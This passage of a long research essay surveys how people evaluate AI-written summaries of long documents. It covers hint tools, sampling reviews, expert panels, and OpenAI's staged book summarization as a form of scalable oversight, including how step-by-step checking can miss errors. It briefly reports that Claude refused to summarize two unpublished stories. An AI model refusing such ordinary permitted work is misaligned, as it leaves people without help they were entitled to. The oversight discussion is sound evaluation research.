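Hints made almost no difference to accuracy, although there was little room for improvement. They saved time mainly on the first few claims. Hand-picked hints nearly halved the time for those but saved only a second per claim over the whole summary, and SuperPAL's hints made raters slower overall. Krishna and colleagues think that raters stopped needing hints as they learned the story. Another possibility is that raters with hints learned less of the story at the start and had to catch up later.

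Either explanation suggests that hints help most when a rater judges only a few claims about each document. Hints might keep helping for longer with a collection of 100,000 words, because raters would take much longer to learn it, but this experiment can't show that.

The altered claims were also easier to check than invented ones. Each began as a true claim, so the story still contained a passage that contradicted the altered version, and a good hint would lead the rater to it. If a summary invents a whole event, the story may contain no passage to highlight.

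### Why raters still read everything

Krishna and colleagues also questioned five raters who had used SuperPAL's hints to judge summaries of stories and biomedical papers, including summaries written by AI models. Four said the hints were sometimes useful, and one said they were useful without qualification. When asked whether the hints would have been enough without reading the whole document, three said no and two said sometimes, for the stories.

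One rater started by skimming but decided it was easier to read the whole document first. Others needed to know the plot to understand a highlighted sentence, which might not name the character it was about. Hints could also mix up similar objects from different parts of a text, especially when the sentences used pronouns. In the biomedical papers, a highlighted finding sometimes came from another study the paper discussed.

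The hints were least helpful for inaccurate summaries, for which one rater called them "often a mess". When a hint didn't support a claim, raters had to search the document thoroughly for names, keywords and synonyms before they could confidently reject it. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend telling raters to read the entire source rather than rely on hints alone. That is sensible for a story that takes 22 minutes to read, but raters can't do it when the source collection is too large.

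If raters see only retrieved passages, they will leave many true claims unresolved. Suppose a summary of the 50 articles has 40 claims, two of them invented, and SuperPAL works as well as it did on the stories. (This is probably optimistic, because a larger collection has many more sentences that look relevant.) The best evidence would be among the top three sentences for about 23 of the 38 supported claims. A rater would be left with 17 unresolved claims, 15 of them true. Rejecting all 17 would give the summary a faithfulness score of 58%, and accepting them all would give it 100%, while the correct score is 95%.

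Researchers can count unresolved claims separately, as they can with cited passages. Showing raters ten sentences per claim would reduce the number of unresolved claims to about 11, but raters would have more to read.

Retrieved passages can also hide disagreements between sources. If a summary gives one of two conflicting death tolls, a program that looks for similar sentences will probably rank those with the same figure first, and the rater may never see the other figure. Searching for "how many people died" instead might find both.

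### Five documents out of fifty

A random sample doesn't favour passages that agree with the summary, but it omits most of the evidence. If k of N documents support a claim and a rater reads n of them at random, the chance of missing all the support is:

chance of missing = C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from N. For a collection of 50 documents, the formula gives:

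| Documents that support the claim | Chance of missing all of them: 5 read | 10 read | 25 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 72% | 50% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 25 | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Failing to find support for a claim in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that the claim is false. Suppose 5% of a summary's claims are invented and each of the others is supported by exactly one document. If a rater reads five documents and finds no support for a claim, the probability that it is invented rises only from 5% to 5.5%, because the rater would also find no support for 90% of the true claims.

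A sample is more useful for finding omissions, as long as many of the sources mention the missing point. If 17 of the 50 articles mention something that the summary leaves out, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

Samples are also good for checking claims about how common something is. Suppose a summary of 100 hotel reviews says that most guests praised the breakfast. A rater reads 20 random reviews and finds that 14 praise it. That gives an estimate of 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 52% to 88%, so the claim is probably true. With seven out of ten reviews, the range would be about 43% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether most guests praised the breakfast. Raters can't check this claim from retrieved passages, because a search for praise of the breakfast will mostly find praise.

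### Which reviews raters see

Summaries of customer reviews should therefore suit random sampling, since readers want to know what most customers thought. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) defines a faithful summary of reviews as one that accurately represents the general consensus. Checking this requires an estimate of how many reviews support each claim. The paper uses a program to make this estimate, on the grounds that large sets of reviews are nearly impossible for a person to sift through.

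When raters have read the reviews, there have usually been few. For *OpinionDigest* (2020), raters saw the eight reviews that the system had summarized, then marked each sentence of the summary as fully, partially or not supported. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023), three raters compared each sentence of a human-written summary with each of eight Amazon reviews separately. This gives a count of the reviews that support a sentence, such as five out of eight, but it takes 24 judgments per sentence and would take 300 with 100 reviews.

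The raters in these studies saw all the reviews that the summary was meant to represent, but products and hotels often have many more reviews than that. According to *OpineSum* (2022), most test sets for this task contain about eight randomly sampled reviews per item, and these may have little in common. A summary can represent those eight reviews perfectly and still mislead readers about what customers in general think.

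Raters don't always read the reviews in larger test sets. *OpineSum* used a test set with 100 reviews for each of 50 hotels. For *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (2023), raters compared systems' summaries with a human-written summary rather than with the reviews. Each judgment took about 90 seconds.

Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, come closest to testing whether the choice of reviews matters. They collected professional summaries of more than 31,000 products, with an average of about 320 customer reviews each. They kept at most 100 reviews per product and gave their summarizers ten. They trained one summarizer on random sets of ten reviews and tested it with both random reviews and reviews that a second program had selected as informative. Their full system, SelSum, used selected reviews in both training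 and testing. Crowd workers then judged whether the reviews supported each sentence of the summaries for 50 products.

| Reviews used in training | Reviews summarized in the test | Full support: overall verdict | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 29% | 39% | 15% |
| Random | Selected | 51% | 51% | 17% |
| Selected | Selected | 66% | 70% | 38% |

The choice of reviews affected the summaries. Bražinskas and colleagues explain that ten randomly chosen reviews often lacked the facts in the professional summary, so the summarizer learned to write things that weren't in the reviews. Drawbacks had the least support in the reviews, perhaps because most reviews were positive. A complaint made by five of 100 customers will be missing from ten random reviews 58% of the time.

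But these results don't show how the choice of reviews affects raters, because the summaries changed too. Bražinskas and colleagues also don't specify whether raters saw the ten reviews the system used or the larger set. If raters saw only the ten, a sentence they rated as having "no support" might have been well supported by the other reviews.

In *Large-Scale and Multi-Perspective Opinion Summarization with Diverse Review Subsets*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same product data and left the same question open. They compared three ways to choose ten reviews: at random, at random from positive or negative reviews as appropriate, and by a program's ranking of how informative each review was. The more selective methods mostly raised the ROUGE scores, by up to about one point when the summarizer used the same method in training and testing. Human raters compared only the final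 system with others, so there are no human ratings of the three methods. Showing raters only the positive reviews when they judge a list of pros would also keep them from noticing if most customers disagreed.

To measure the effect on raters, researchers would need to keep the summaries fixed and randomly assign raters to see ten random reviews, ten selected ones or the full set. With reviews capped at 100 per product, the products in this dataset have about 78 reviews each, or roughly 3,150 words, which take 13 minutes to read. Three raters per product could therefore read the full sets for 50 products in only about 33 hours of combined reading time. Researchers could then use their verdicts to estimate how often raters who see only ten reviews reject sentences that other reviews support.

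## Raters who already know the material

Researchers can hire raters who have already read the sources for their own reasons, and pay them only for the judging. These raters can notice what a summary leaves out, which someone with a few excerpts can't do. They can also reject an invented event because they know nothing like it happens in the sources. Both abilities depend on how much they remember.

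### Readers of recent novels

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, used this approach for whole books. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, they found 14 native English speakers who said they had read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. They then bought 26 of the books these readers listed. Famous older novels have many more readers, but AI models have probably seen those novels, and other people's summaries of them, in training. (Two of the 26 books came out before 2023 and one is nonfiction, so "recent novels" is only roughly right.)

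The books averaged 121,000 tokens, or about 91,000 words. Reading all 26 once at 240 words a minute would have taken about 165 hours, which nobody had to pay for.

Five AI models summarized the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and copied out passages as evidence. They had the full text beside the claims and could search it. A reader earned $200 for judging all the summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours on average. Payments to readers totaled $5,200.

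That is about five and a half minutes per claim. Krishna and colleagues' raters took a median of 41 seconds on short stories, but they only had to answer yes or no. Writing reasons and finding quotations probably explains much of the difference. Knowing the book saved the reading time, but careful judging still took more than a working day.

Kim and colleagues examined 205 unfaithful claims and found that refuting half of them required indirect reasoning. The book directly contradicted another 37%. For example, one summary said a character had a brief affair with a doctor, but in the book she married him. Indirect cases were less clear. One summary said that a character stirred up tension with a palace server, but the reader thought the scene only showed someone being protective.

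A claim about R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* shows the advantage of having read the whole book. According to the summary, a writer's mother finds out that another woman has sold her daughter's manuscript, and confronts the woman. The reader rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens. A rater working from retrieved passages could have searched for a long time without being sure that the book had no such scene.

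Other people can't easily check the verdicts of raters who have already read the book. For 107 claims, readers found no passage to quote. When they did find one, it often wasn't enough for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claim. One reader could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true, but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

Readers also used knowledge from outside the book. One rejected the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series because it is the second, a fact the book doesn't mention. The rejection was correct, but the same kind of knowledge could lead a reader to accept a claim that the book doesn't support.

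The readers' general comments gave evidence about coverage without requiring a reference summary or list of questions. Readers complained of omissions in 52% to 85% of summaries, depending on the model, and between a third and two-thirds of summaries lacked key events. These comments can't provide a coverage score, because a reader who mentioned one omission didn't have to list the rest.

Raters marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models. All five models date from early 2024 or before, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

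### One rater per book

For two of the 26 books, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read the book. The two readers' labels matched on 105 of 115 claims (91.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. This result is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it holds for the other 24 books.

Those 24 had one rater each because it was difficult and expensive to find several people who had read the same new book. Finding them was probably the bigger problem, since paying a second rater for every book would have added only about $5,200.

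The researchers therefore also checked whether readers were consistent with themselves. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries a reader had judged. They found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning, one from each summary, and the reader had given both claims the same label in every pair. If readers changed their labels 6% of the time, all 46 pairs would still match about one time in 17. More importantly, a reader who misremembers a plot will probably misremember it the same way a few hours later, so this check can rule out random labelling without showing that the labels were correct.

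### Writers judging summaries of their own stories

Writers already know their own stories well, so they can evaluate summaries of them. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, eight of whom had a writing degree, and asked them for unpublished short stories that had never appeared online. The writers supplied 25 stories, averaging about 3,200 words, and received $50 for each story and its evaluation. Because the stories were unpublished, models could not have copied their analysis from reviews.

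GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized the stories, although Claude refused two. The writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 on coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis of the story's themes. Each writer took 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes when they tried the same job.

Reading an average story takes only about 14 minutes at 240 words a minute, and reading the three summaries takes another six. The researchers must have spent most of their time on something else, presumably rereading and looking things up. If so, knowing the material saves much more time than the first reading takes. The writers' speed is a little worrying, though, because the six minutes needed to read the summaries leave them at most four for twelve scores and a ranking.

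Some evidence suggests that these quick scores missed errors. After scoring the summaries, seven of the nine writers reread them and highlighted individual mistakes. A faithfulness score of 4 meant that everything was correct, yet summaries with that score had an average of 0.89 highlighted faithfulness errors. A few bad summaries could account for that average, but some writers evidently gave full marks to summaries in which they later found mistakes. Even expert raters may need to check a summary piece by piece.

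Even by the quick scores, most summaries had problems. Only 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's got full marks for faithfulness. (All three models date from 2023, so these figures are out of date too.)

Many of the errors involved things the story only implied. In one case, the narrator says the cold settled into him on a summit. The writer meant that he died there, but the summary said he had decided to stay. An outsider might have accepted the summary, which is a good reason to ask the author. But asking the author also changes the standard, because authors know what they intended as well as what they wrote. If most careful readers would miss the death, it's debatable whether the summary or the story is at fault.

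The form included a question about whether the summary captured what the writer had "hoped to communicate". This is reasonable for fiction but would be a poor question about a drug trial, where a summary should reflect the results even if the investigators had hoped for others.

Each story has only one author, so Subbiah and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between equally informed raters. They could have found out which errors only the author notices by hiring other readers to judge the same summaries against the full story.

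### Near and deep expertise

A subject expert knows a summary's field but may have read few of its sources. Hwang and colleagues studied how much this matters for deep research reports on computer science. They hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, at an average of $31 an hour. The experts read three reports on the same question and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes.

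Two experts judged each of 200 questions, which would have taken about 317 hours and cost roughly $9,800. They agreed on 55% of the pairs of reports, counting it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs get half credit, but that can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. They may have meant full credit, in which case the experts picked opposite winners for about 17% of pairs.

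The experts agreed 73% of the time when comparing a strong system with a weak one, and 55% of the time when comparing the two best systems. They also valued different things. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

In that first exercise, the researchers assigned questions at random. They then ran two smaller exercises with questions closer to each expert's knowledge:

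- Near expertise: four experts sorted existing questions into those within, near or outside their field. Each judged five questions, with those inside the field taking priority. This gave 60 pairs of reports.
- Deep expertise: all five experts wrote five new questions each on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. This gave 75 pairs.

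Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' preferences with the scores of an AI judge. The two matched for 65% of pairs with near expertise and 57% with deep expertise, and the researchers conclude that the AI judge is closer to a near expert than to a deep one. That is plausible, but with so few pairs, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The two exercises also used different questions, and one of the systems was different. Elicit, whose reports the experts tended to rank lower than the AI judge did, was included only in the near exercise. When the experts and the AI judge assessed whether each paragraph was relevant to the question, agreement was higher for the deep experts (55%) than for the near ones (43%).

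In a follow-up experiment, the researchers returned to 151 paragraphs where an expert and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed the expert the AI's reasoning when it was available. The expert could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. Near and deep experts both kept their own answers only 15% to 17% of the time, but near experts switched more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

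Near experts may have switched because the AI explained something they hadn't known, or because they weren't confident enough to resist a fluent explanation. Nobody established which answers were correct, so the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. Knowing which is more common would help anyone who plans to show raters an AI's opinion.

In a similar study from medicine, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists each reviewed 20 research summaries, four for each of five clinical questions. AI systems wrote some of the summaries and specialists wrote the others. The raters judged whether each summary was correct, complete, concise and clinically useful, said which they preferred, and tried to identify the human-written ones. Standard automatic metrics did not adequately capture their preferences.

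A headache specialist is well placed to judge whether a summary would help in a clinic. Completeness is harder to judge, because it depends on every relevant study, including those the specialist has never read. Specialists may also mark a surprising claim as wrong because it contradicts what they learned, even when a new trial supports it. Expertise isn't a reliable substitute for checking the evidence. In *DeepFact*, specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers.

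### Combining the judgments of a panel

When several experts judge the same summary, researchers usually want one answer. Suppose three experts rate a summary's reliability from 1 to 5. Two give it 5, but the third has read the trial it depends on, knows that the main figure is wrong, and gives it 1. How much the third expert's correct judgment affects the result depends on how the panel combines its judgments.

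Averaging gives 3.7, a score that none of the three experts chose. *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the ratings of three business experts for each of 50 commercial reports. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusually strict or lenient rater, and is sensible when every rating is an equally good guess. But a reader who sees only the 3.7 is likely to infer mild dissatisfaction and won't learn that one expert found a serious error.

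**Majority vote** gives a rating of 5 and discards the third expert's objection. Cheng and colleagues used the majority rating to test an AI judge, which matched it 94% of the time. In this example, an AI judge that missed the error would count as correct.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), the majority vote of seven physicians set the standard for whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. A single physician's agreement with that standard had a kappa of 0.67, and a panel of ten AI models reached 0.81 for one of the two systems tested. The AI panel was therefore at least as good as one physician at predicting the majority. But when three physicians find a fact missing and four don't, the three are counted as wrong even if the fact is missing.

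Majority voting works well when each rater is usually right, but an error that is hard to notice is exactly the kind that most raters miss. If three experts work independently, their chances of catching it are:

| Chance that each expert notices the error | At least one notices | A majority notices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

When each expert has a 40% chance of noticing an error, a majority vote of three experts catches slightly fewer errors than one expert would. Accepting every objection would catch many more errors but also produce more false alarms. If each expert wrongly objects to 5% of correct claims, at least one of the three will object to 14% of them, while a majority will object to less than 1%.

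**Discussion** lets the third expert show the others the trial. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), pairs of specialists examined hospital patients' records and had to agree on a diagnosis before scoring an AI model's diagnosis, which should have kept the model from influencing theirs. The researchers chose consensus because no single standard of correctness fitted such varied illnesses. Discussion works best for a minority with evidence to point to. A junior expert who only remembers reading something may give way to a confident senior colleague, and the final record won't show that they disagreed. Collecting everyone's verdicts before the discussion would at least preserve the disagreement.

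In **adjudication**, another person reviews the raters' disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two oncologists reviewed each patient's records without seeing each other's answers or any AI output. They agreed on 65.2% of about 500 items. A senior haematologist reviewed the rest, and the researchers then kept another 28.6% of the total and excluded 6.2%.

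Of the roughly 143 items kept after adjudication, about 56 had equivalent answers, and another 52 had clinically insignificant differences. Only about 12 had a clinically significant disagreement. Researchers couldn't have known from the agreement rate alone that much of the apparent disagreement was harmless.

An adjudicator can side with one correct expert against several mistaken ones, but only if they recognize the better evidence. If both oncologists overlook the same entry, the item never reaches the adjudicating haematologist. Excluding unresolved items tends to remove the hardest ones, so the remaining set may make an AI system look better than it is.

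A mixed procedure seems best for checking summaries. Experts would judge claims independently, and an adjudicator would check the sources for any claim that at least one expert rejected. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the claims that everyone accepted, to catch shared mistakes. This way, a single objection is enough to prompt a check, false alarms can be overturned, and the adjudicator reads only what is needed to settle particular claims.

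### Memory and shared reading

Memory is the least tested part of this approach. *FABLES* relied on readers' own reports that they had read the books, and neither of its quality checks measured how much they remembered. Forgetting a passage might matter little, since readers could search the text. A false claim that sounds right is a bigger danger, because they may see no reason to look it up. For example, someone who read a romance six months ago may accept an invented quarrel between the couple because the book contained several quarrels.

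Researchers could test how fading memory affects raters by recruiting some people who finished the book last week and others who finished it a year ago, then hiding claims already known to be true or false among the ones they rate. Half of each group would be able to search the book. If the people who finished it a year ago are less accurate only when they can't search, fading memory mainly slows raters down. If they are less accurate even when they can search, they are accepting false claims without checking, and researchers should limit how long ago raters read the source.

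Relying on existing readers also limits which texts researchers can study. In *FABLES*, the readers' tastes determined the sample, and 12 of the 26 books are at least partly romances. A book club or university course would supply several people who had recently read the same text, although they may have discussed it and picked up each other's misunderstandings.

For a collection of fifty articles, there may be no raters who already know all the material. The best candidates are probably people who have just finished a systematic review, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question and assess each one. Researchers who had reviewed trials of hospital air filters, for example, would have read every trial they included and could check a summary against their notes instead of relying on memory. But they would also have published their own conclusion, and might judge a summary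 harshly if it reached a different one.

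## Summarizing books in stages so that people can judge each step

Hiring people who already know a book works for judging a few dozen summaries, but training an AI model on human feedback can take tens of thousands of judgments. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried to collect these judgments from raters who hadn't read the books. They had a model summarize novels in stages, so that a rater could judge one stage at a time from a page or two of text.

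### Why novels

Wu and colleagues wanted to test a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. One example they give is a summary of an entire sub-field of science, which takes a lot of time and expertise to judge. A summary of a novel also takes a long time to judge, but requires little expertise. Their raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. Checking a book summary was therefore slow but possible, so the researchers could find out at the end whether judging in stages had worked. They chose mainly fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarize.

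The longer-term reason, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), is that as AI models take on more complex tasks, people will find it harder to evaluate the results and may miss subtle problems.

### The proposals behind the experiment

The idea of dividing up a task to make it easier to supervise came from two proposals published in 2018. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called theirs iterated amplification:

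1. A person breaks a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

For example, someone could ask about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person may be able to divide that question into parts without reading the whole document.

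Christiano and colleagues tested this only on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of a person. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while the models trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of answers. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

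The other proposal, recursive reward modeling, focuses on helping people judge outputs. A reward model is a program that learns to predict how people would rate an output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI system trained to write fantasy novels. People would otherwise have to read each novel to rate it, so helper models summarize the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. People train the helpers first, on these easier tasks.

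This works only if judging a task is easier than doing it. The helpers also have to cover every aspect that matters, because the new system may do anything with an aspect they neglect. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

### Learning from comparisons

The training method came from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who worked with short Reddit posts. Raters read a post and chose the better of two summaries. A reward model then learned to give each summary a score, r, that predicts these choices:

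probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. Finally, the summarizer practised writing summaries and learned to increase this reward:

reward = r − β × log(p_new ÷ p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the summarizer now assigns the summary it wrote, and p_start is the probability it assigned before this practice. The second term discourages the summarizer from writing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on and may score too highly.

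Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by the posters themselves about 65% of the time, after adjusting for length. Raters agreed with the researchers' own choices 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Checking the raters this way was practical because a Reddit post takes about a minute to read.

### Dividing up a book

Wu and colleagues used a simple program to divide each book:

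1. Split the text into sections of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. A book has about 200 of them on average.
2. Summarize each section in at most 128 tokens.
3. Join 10 to 13 of these summaries together and summarize the result.
4. Join up to eight of the new summaries, summarize them, and continue until one summary remains.

Most books took four rounds of summarizing, all done by the same model. Its input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide some context on the story so far.

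Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, which needed only three rounds:

| Text | Pieces | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 sections | 25,433 |
| Summaries of sections | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

The intermediate summaries make it easier to trace a claim back to the text. A rater who doubts an event in the final summary can look for it in the seven summaries one level below (692 words), then in the section summaries under the relevant one (about 830 words), and then in one section of the play (about 350 words). At 240 words a minute, that takes eight minutes, while reading the play takes 106. Wu and colleagues point out that this works for relatively isolated facts. It doesn't help a rater find what the summary leaves out.

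### Training on one step at a time

Raters supplied two kinds of training data. In a demonstration, a rater wrote a summary of the text at one step, and the model learned to imitate it. In a comparison, a rater chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers used these choices as Stiennon and colleagues had. The criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence and, at the later steps, describing the larger story rather than listing events.

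Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. This was a section of the book at first, and later the model's own earlier summaries, which raters had to treat as correct.

For section summaries, the researchers estimated that raters needed 2.5 minutes to read the section, 4 to write a demonstration and 1.5 to make a comparison. Raters usually made three comparisons per section, which spread out the reading time, so in practice a comparison took 1.8 minutes and a demonstration about 6.5. Comparisons also became a better use of raters' time as the data grew. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons was significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

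Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues calculate that people could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

That saving applies to training, where raters can judge a few steps from each of many books. Checking every step of one book's summary takes roughly as long as reading the book. For a book with 200 sections, a rater who spent 2.5 minutes reading each section and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries of it would need about 13 hours.

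### The test with people who had read the books

For the final evaluation, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading alone took about 960 hours, at 12 hours per book for each rater. The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

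Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than people's. The paper's abstract describes the model as matching human quality for about 5% of books, but the detailed results count summaries. Each version of the model wrote three summaries for each of 40 books, so 5% is either two books or six summaries. Both numbers are small, but in 2021 it was impressive that a model that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time could do this at all.

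Summaries of whole books were rated much lower than any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues explain that errors from every level add up in the final summary. If each of four rounds preserves a fact 95% of the time, the fact reaches the final summary intact only 81% of the time. The lower ratings are some evidence on the question that Leike and colleagues had left open, and they suggest that mistakes accumulate unless something corrects them.

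Training on the later steps didn't solve the problem. Models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on all the steps, and the last model trained on everything was worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't fully explain this, but one likely cause is that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the feedback was poorest at the steps closest to the final summary.

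Raters most often complained that the model confused characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and narrates the story as a ghost. One summary, rated 2 out of 7, had her friend Mo die instead and then watch her mother at a wedding. A first-person narrator is probably easy to misidentify from 450 words of text.

### Faithful at every step and still wrong

Raters who see only one step cannot detect some errors. Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the section containing the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater who read only that section could easily have accepted the error.

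In other cases, a rater could examine every step carefully and find nothing false. Suppose a short detective novel has three sections:

| Step | Text the rater sees | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Anna quarrels with her uncle about his will. A description of her house mentions that the hall clock runs an hour fast. | Anna quarrels with her uncle about his will. |
| Section 2 | Anna spends the evening at home and goes out as the hall clock strikes ten. | Anna stays at home until ten. |
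| Section 3 | Someone shot the uncle at half past nine that evening. A jury acquits Anna because her housekeeper heard the clock strike ten as she left. Anna goes home and turns the clock back an hour. | Someone shot the uncle at half past nine. A jury acquits Anna because she was at home until ten. |
| Final summary | The three summaries above | Anna quarrels with her uncle about his will. She is at home when someone shoots him, and a jury acquits her. |

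Anna actually left at nine, in time to commit the murder, and an attentive reader can work this out from the novel's last line. In the final summary she is innocent, even though each summary is faithful to the text it summarizes.

Raters also judge coverage, but that wouldn't help much here. The clock is a minor detail in section 1, and a rater who has read only section 3 might think that Anna is adjusting it for the end of summer time. Showing the model its earlier summaries doesn't help either, since none of them mentions that the clock is fast. Wu and colleagues recognize this weakness and give the example of mysteries, where early details turn out to matter only later. A theme can disappear in the same way if it depends on many hints, such as signs of growing resentment, that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

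They would have preferred to let raters consult the original text, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They decided against it because their models could read so little text at once and it would have made the raters' task harder. Access to the text would help a rater confused by contradictory summaries. But in the example nothing looks contradictory, so a rater would have no reason to search the text for the clock.

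It might be better to divide the task by asking questions, as in iterated amplification. Asking "Is there any reason to doubt Anna's alibi?" could lead the model to keep the detail about the clock. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with questions about books and film scripts. When they included the question at every step, they judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model has to go through the whole book again for each question, and somebody still has to think of the right question.

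### Bringing back the source text

Later researchers kept the stages but usually instructed a general-purpose model to summarize and merge instead of training one specially. *BooookScore* (2023) compared this method with having a model read a book in order and keep updating one summary. Merging gave more coherent summaries, but they could lack detail. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both methods for books too long for a model to read at once.

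Ou and Lapata tried to stop errors from growing by giving the model passages from the source at each merge, either alongside the intermediate summaries or in place of them. The table shows results for novels with the larger of their two models. One automatic score measures whether the source supports the summary, and the other measures how many facts the summary shares with an expert's summary.

| Method | Support from the source (AlignScore) | Facts shared with the expert's summary (PRISMA) |
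|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merging | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging summaries with extracted key sentences | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Merging extracted key sentences only | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Merging cited passages only | 78.4 | 21.8 |

Replacing the summaries with cited passages greatly improved support but nearly halved the other score. The resulting summaries often focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, which can be accurate without being important. Keeping both the summaries and the passages was the best compromise, though only modestly better than ordinary merging. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that combines findings from many documents, adopts the idea of replacing intermediate summaries with source text. These results are a reason to check what such a system leaves out.

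Source passages can correct a merge that garbles a fact, but they probably wouldn't restore the detail about the clock. The program chooses key sentences from each section at the start, and at later levels it chooses only from passages it has already kept. If it doesn't pick the sentence about the clock in the first round, it can't pick it later.

Another approach is to put each passage through fewer merges. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) notes that every merge risks inventing or losing something, so it merges many pairs of passages at once instead of one pair after another. Reducing 64 passages to four by merging one pair at a time could put some text through as many as 60 merges, while merging all the pairs in each round takes four rounds. If each merge had a 1% chance of damaging a fact, the fact would survive 60 merges 55% of the time and four merges 96% of the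 time. This method, too, protects only facts that were in the original passages.

### Models that read the whole book

Many models can now read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to summarize it in stages because of its length. A model with both the clock and the acquittal in its input could connect them, but it might not.

Evidence is mixed on whether models write better summaries when they read everything at once. In Ou and Lapata's study, summaries made by ordinary merging shared more facts with the experts' summaries than one-pass summaries did (42.2 against 35.2). But the one-pass model could take only 128,000 tokens and the novels averaged 133,000, so it may not have seen the endings of the longer ones. For the one novel they checked by hand, about 60% of the claims in the summaries were correct with either method. For sets of about 100 documents, the expert in Pratapa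 and Mitamura's study preferred one-pass summaries to merged ones. Both studies used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about today's best models.

Even if one-pass summaries are better, raters still can't read the book in a few minutes, and they no longer have intermediate summaries to check or trace. Christiano and colleagues anticipated that a model trained by iterated amplification, which divides a task into subquestions only to produce training data, might solve the task in a completely different way. They considered this flexibility important because handling the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that a model could eventually learn from the staged system to summarize a book directly.

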